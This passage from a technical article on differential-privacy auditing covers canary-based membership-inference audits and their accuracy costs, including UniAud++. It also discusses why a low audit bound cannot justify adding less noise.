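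Marek and colleagues propose separate tests for these situations. In one, the attacker already knows whether a record was in the pretraining data and tries to determine whether it was also in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning ε applies to this test. In another, the attacker tries to determine whether the record was in both datasets or in neither, and no finite ε applies unless the pretraining was also differentially private.

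Private fine-tuning does little to remove what a model has already memorised. After most kinds of fine-tuning, Pythia could usually still reproduce more than 460 pretraining samples word for word. Prefix tuning at ε = 0.1 lowered the number only to about 430.

### Direction of the error and available checks

In the table, "too low" means the audit may miss real leakage, and "too high" means its bound may exceed the ε that applies to one record.

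| Kind of dependence | Likely error | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of non-members in the training data | Too low | Search the training data for close relatives and apply the same cut-off to members and non-members |
| Provider knows the audit set before training | Too low | Keep withheld canaries secret, or use data that did not exist at the time of training and correct for the shift |
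| Canaries that resemble one another, each with its own coin | Too low | Use less similar canaries; the one-run bound stays valid |
| k linked records included or withheld together | Too high | Compare the bound with kε, or toss a separate coin for each record |
| Members and non-members from different sources | Usually too high | Test unseen records from the members' source, or reshuffle the data and retrain |
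| Real members with relatives in the training data, generated non-members without | Too high | Use only members that have no close relatives |
| Audit data also in the pretraining data, members and non-members alike | Possibly too low | Repeat the audit with records that are absent from the pretraining data |
| Only the members in the pretraining data | Too high | Run the same audit on the model as it was before fine-tuning |

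## What an audit costs in model accuracy

An auditor who puts canaries into a model that people will use changes how well it works. Coin flips keep some good records out of the training data, and the model may learn wrong answers from the canaries that are included. The developer may have to use settings that suit the audit better than the task. Some audits also add parameters unrelated to the task. Papers usually report a single accuracy figure that combines these effects.

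### Records left out of training

When the canaries in a one-run audit are real training records, each one has an even chance of being left out of training. A developer with 50,000 records who makes 2,000 of them canaries leaves out about 1,000, or 2% of the data. With 10,000 canaries, about 5,000 records are left out, or 10%. The number left out varies little, with a standard deviation of 22 records in the first case and 50 in the second.

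Losing training records reduces accuracy more when training is private, because DP-SGD adds the same total noise to a batch whatever its size. At a fixed sampling rate, removing 10% of the records makes batches 10% smaller, which raises the noise in the average gradient by 11%. Even without this extra noise, the missing data would increase error. If error is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of records, which is a rough assumption, a 22% error rate would rise to 22.2% after losing 2% of the data and to 23.2% after losing 10%.

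Accuracy can fall much more for small groups than it does on average. If a hospital has 40 scans of a rare tumour and all of them are canaries, the model trains on about 20. Auditors have a reason to pick such records because unusual examples are easier to detect. The IBIS method from *Detectability without Interference*, for example, takes highly influential photographs out of the ordinary training data and turns them into canaries.

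Steinke and colleagues avoided the problem in their black-box tests by taking canaries from CIFAR-10's test set, so the coin flips removed nothing from the usual training data. This leaves fewer images for testing, because those the model trained on can no longer be used to measure its accuracy on new images. The withheld canaries can still be used for testing, and most developers set some records aside for that anyway. But the developer must not use the withheld canaries to choose training settings, because the finished model would then depend on records that the audit treats as absent.

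An unfair coin would also keep more data in training. If each of 10,000 canaries has a 90% chance of inclusion, only about 1,000 are left out. Steinke and colleagues' theorem covers this case, but they doubt that an unfair coin is useful. With a fair coin and ε = 1, access to the model can raise the chance that a "member" guess is right from 50% to at most 73%. With the unfair coin, the chance can rise only from 90% to 96%, and this smaller increase is harder to distinguish from luck.

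### Harmful canaries and favourable settings

The best available measurement of the total loss of accuracy comes from Steinke and colleagues' white-box audit of CIFAR-10 training at ε = 8. The model was 76% accurate with 5,000 canaries, compared with 78% without an audit. Those canaries were artificial gradients, so 5,000 mislabelled photographs might change accuracy by a very different amount.

A mislabelled photograph interferes directly with what the model learns from correctly labelled ones, because both affect the same outputs. Clipping limits the harm from each mislabelled photograph, but Liu and Xiong found that mislabelled canaries reduced accuracy significantly even when they made up only a small part of the training data.

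Training settings can reduce a model's accuracy more than the canaries do. Liu and Xiong point out that auditors tend to choose a large learning rate or batch size to get the highest bound, and that the bound drops once they also try to keep the model accurate. Annamalai and De Cristofaro got some of the highest black-box bounds from CIFAR-10 models that were about 30 percentage points less accurate than the best private ones.

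Data augmentation and weight averaging are another example. When the researchers trained a model without these techniques, the true positive rate for IBIS canaries more than tripled. That model also made 50 passes through the data instead of 20, which probably accounts for some of the increase. An auditor could make the test much more sensitive by asking the developer to turn off these techniques, but developers use them because they usually make a model more accurate.

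A stronger audit does not always reduce accuracy. High sampling rates make audits stronger, and Pradhan and colleagues note that developers often choose them anyway because they give better accuracy at the same ε.

### Why detectability and accuracy pull apart

A loss-based attack works only if the model does better on its training examples than on other examples, but a model that is good at its task does nearly as well on both.

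Liu and Xiong's experiment with artificial data, which showed that shared features hide individual examples, also measured accuracy. They generated the input for an example with label y as

a · N(y, 0.1²) + b · N(0, 0.1²),

where N(m, s²) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Examples with the same label share the first term almost exactly, so a model can use it to classify new examples. The second term is each example's own noise.

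With b = 50, the individual noise has a standard deviation of 5, while the shared terms for neighbouring labels differ by only 1. Removing the shared term (a = 0) helped membership inference but widened the gap between training and test performance. Nothing then connected the inputs to the labels, so the network could fit its training examples only by memorising them and could do no better than chance on new ones. Keeping the shared term and reducing the noise raised test accuracy, narrowed the gap and made membership inference worse.

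Random inputs with random labels therefore work very well as canaries but don't help the model learn its task. However, the experiment is about averages, and a model can classify nearly all new photographs correctly while still having memorised a few unusual ones from its training set, so high accuracy is not evidence of privacy.

### Ordinary, mislabelled and poisoned-start audits

Liu and Xiong looked for the same conflict using real photographs. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights at a claimed ε of 8, usually with 2,000 canaries and 100 passes through the data. One audit used ordinary photographs as canaries and another used mislabelled ones. In a third, which they call "poisoned", the auditor prepared the starting weights by training without privacy for 50 passes on 5,000 extra photographs.

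Across the settings, higher bounds tended to come with lower test accuracy. Mislabelled photographs gave higher bounds than ordinary ones, but the resulting models had no useful accuracy. The poisoned start appeared to give both a high bound and good test accuracy.

The table gives bounds from Liu and Xiong's later tests on CIFAR-10. The claimed ε was again 8, and the 2,000 canaries were the only training data.

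| Network | Ordinary photographs | Mislabelled photographs | Poisoned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.193 | 1.219 | 0.834 |
| ViT-Small | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.483 |
| ViT-Base | 0.153 | 0.739 | 0.411 |

Mislabelled photographs gave better audits than the poisoned start on two of the three networks, so the poisoned start's main attraction is accuracy, which comes from the extra data. If the 5,000 photographs are public, the developer could pretrain on them and get a better model without any audit. If they are private, the stated ε does not cover them, and the developer has given up their privacy to measure the protection of the other records. Liu and Xiong leave the poisoned start out of their later accuracy comparisons for this reason.

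### UniAud++ and its separate task

UniAud++ is Liu and Xiong's attempt to get useful bounds from a model that also has to be accurate. It gives the network a second task, which exists only for the audit. For photographs, it works like this:

1. The auditor picks m real training photographs, which all stay in the training data with their correct labels. Each one gets a "trigger", a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a random colour.
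2. The auditor draws a random "tag" for each of these photographs from 100 possible tags.
3. The developer adds a second output layer that predicts the tag. It uses the same internal features as the layer that predicts the label.
4. For a photograph with a tag, the training loss is the loss on the label plus λ times the loss on the tag. Other photographs have only the first part.
5. After training, the auditor runs UniAud's self-comparison, using the second layer's losses on each canary's real tag and on a fresh one.

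The audit withholds no records and corrupts no labels. The extra layer is also small. ViT-Small represents an image as 384 numbers, so 100 tags need 38,400 weights, less than 0.2% of the network's 22 million.

With only 100 tags, each of 2,000 canaries shares its tag with about 19 others. A larger output layer would allow more tags but add parameters. Liu and Xiong instead propose giving each canary several tags. Choosing two from 100 gives 4,950 combinations without enlarging the layer.

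They tested the method on three kinds of model:

- For a pre-trained ViT-Small, accuracy was almost the same as in an audit with ordinary photographs, and the bound was much higher.
- For a CNN trained from random weights, accuracy was higher than with ordinary photographs, and the bound was comparable to the one from mislabelled photographs.
- For GPT-2, new tokens do the work of the triggers and tags, so the model needs no second layer or second loss. The canaries took the place of normal text in training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 records. With enough training data, they made almost no difference to the model's loss on normal text. The bound first rose and then fell as the number of canaries increased.

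These results show that UniAud++ reduces accuracy less than other one-run audits do, but not that it avoids any loss. In the image tests, coin flips had excluded half of the canaries from the comparison model's training data. Liu and Xiong attribute the CNN's higher accuracy to the records that UniAud++ kept.

Clipping reduces accuracy further, because DP-SGD limits the length of each photograph's whole gradient, and the label and the tag share that limit. Suppose that the label's gradient alone would reach the limit, and that the tag's gradient is equally long before weighting and at right angles to it. With a tag weight of λ = 1, the label's part shrinks to 1/√2, or 71%, of its length without the tag. Over 2,000 canaries, this is like losing about 590 records. With λ = 3, it is like losing about 1,370, which is more than the 1,000 that an ordinary one-run audit would withhold. A heavier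 tag weight strengthens the audit but shrinks the label's part, so UniAud++ reduces the conflict between auditing and accuracy without removing it.

### How much UniAud++ changes the training

For photographs, UniAud++ breaks Liu and Xiong's own rule against changing the implementation, because the second loss changes every canary's gradient and adds a hyperparameter, λ. The developer has to write code for the extra layer and the combined loss, and a mistake there could break the guarantee the audit is meant to test. For example, if the code clipped the two gradients separately and then added them, one record could contribute up to 2C instead of C.

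The auditor also needs the outputs of the second layer, which a customer would not normally see. The method therefore suits a developer who plans for an audit before training. A regulator or customer who sees only the usual outputs cannot use it. The GPT-2 version is less intrusive, because the developer only has to extend the vocabulary and add the canaries to the data.

The bound measures how well the model memorises an artificial tag. The tag is part of a training record, so this is a fair test of the privacy guarantee, provided that the auditor compares the result with a replacement ε. But a model may memorise a random tag much more or much less readily than the details of a photograph. So although Liu and Xiong present UniAud++ as a way to measure the risk to a particular dataset, for photographs it seems better suited to checking that the training code was correct.

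### Audits that leave the released model alone

Accuracy doesn't matter if nobody is going to use the model. In an implementation audit, the developer can train a model only on canaries, as in UniAud, and delete it afterwards.

Auditing a disposable model can't measure how much the released model reveals about its own training records. It may also understate a fault if the disposable model's settings differ from the real ones. Tramèr and colleagues found an error that made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size. The noise was 4,096 times too small, but in a test run with batches of 20 it would have been only 20 times too small.

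Multi-run audits also avoid reducing the model's accuracy, because they usually change only one record. Pradhan and colleagues saw no discernible effect on accuracy from their canaries. But these audits take a lot of computing time. At low sampling rates, the estimates were still rising at 2,500 models per estimate, so even that many models were too few.

The multi-run audit in *Detectability without Interference* needed 1,288 training runs. If each run took 1,000 hours, the training would take about 1.3 million hours. One-run audits can also have large overheads. Making the IBIS canaries took about nine times as long as training the small network they were used to test.

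Post-hoc audits do not reduce a model's accuracy, because they begin after it has been trained. Kalemaj and colleagues give this as a reason for their method. They warn that withholding too many records or adding unusual canaries may make a model worse, and that changing the data pipeline of a large production system takes considerable engineering work.

In return, post-hoc audits need stronger assumptions about the data. They may also use up data. The label audit, for example, used half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs to train the reference model. A company can avoid this if it has an earlier version of its own model to use as the reference.

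### Using a low result to justify less noise

Noise usually reduces a private model's accuracy far more than an audit does. A developer whose audit gives a bound near zero might therefore argue that the noise is excessive and retrain the model with less.

The argument for accepting a larger ε has some force. The stated ε covers the worst case, which may be far too pessimistic for attackers who see only a finished model's outputs. In Kazmi and colleagues' image tests, even fairly light noise (ε = 10) cut the one-run audit's bound by about four-fifths. Raising ε can also improve accuracy substantially. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 10 added about 30 percentage points for one of the label-privacy algorithms that Kalemaj and colleagues tested.

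But an audit gives only a lower bound on ε, and a safety argument needs an upper one. A weak attack could explain a low result just as well as pessimistic theory. Boglioni and colleagues' figures for ordinary photographs show what could go wrong:

| Claimed ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary photographs | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.170 | 0.134 | 0.148 |

A developer who relied on this audit could move from ε = 2 to ε = 8 and see the bound rise by only 0.017. The bound barely changes with the amount of noise, so the audit would not reveal that the privacy guarantee had weakened.

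An audit that tests only ordinary photographs might find almost no leakage even when the noise is removed altogether. *Detectability without Interference* trained models without privacy, augmentation or weight averaging. At a 5% false positive rate, its attack had a true positive rate of 6% on ordinary photographs, almost exactly what guessing would give, but it detected every mislabelled photograph.

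A stronger audit makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. Judging by the bounds from Steinke and colleagues' white-box audit, a developer who kept reducing the noise until that audit's lower bound on ε reached 2 would end up with a guarantee of about ε = 4.5. The developer would also have an incentive to choose a weaker audit, because it would permit less noise and so a more accurate model. Once people have copies of a model, the developer can't add noise to those copies when someone invents a better attack.

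Steinke and colleagues suggest looking for an estimate of the "true" privacy loss that lies between the audit's lower bound and the proof's upper bound. Such an estimate would be more useful than either bound for choosing how much noise to add, but they say it is unclear what it should guarantee or how to interpret it.

Better proofs are a sounder way to reduce noise. When a tighter accounting method, such as Abadi and colleagues', lowers the provable ε for the same training, a developer with a fixed privacy target can add less noise and keep the guarantee. A low bound from a strong attack may suggest where to look for the next such improvement. Until then, a developer who wants the accuracy of ε = 8 can train at ε = 8, but should state 8 as the guarantee and report the audit's bound separately.
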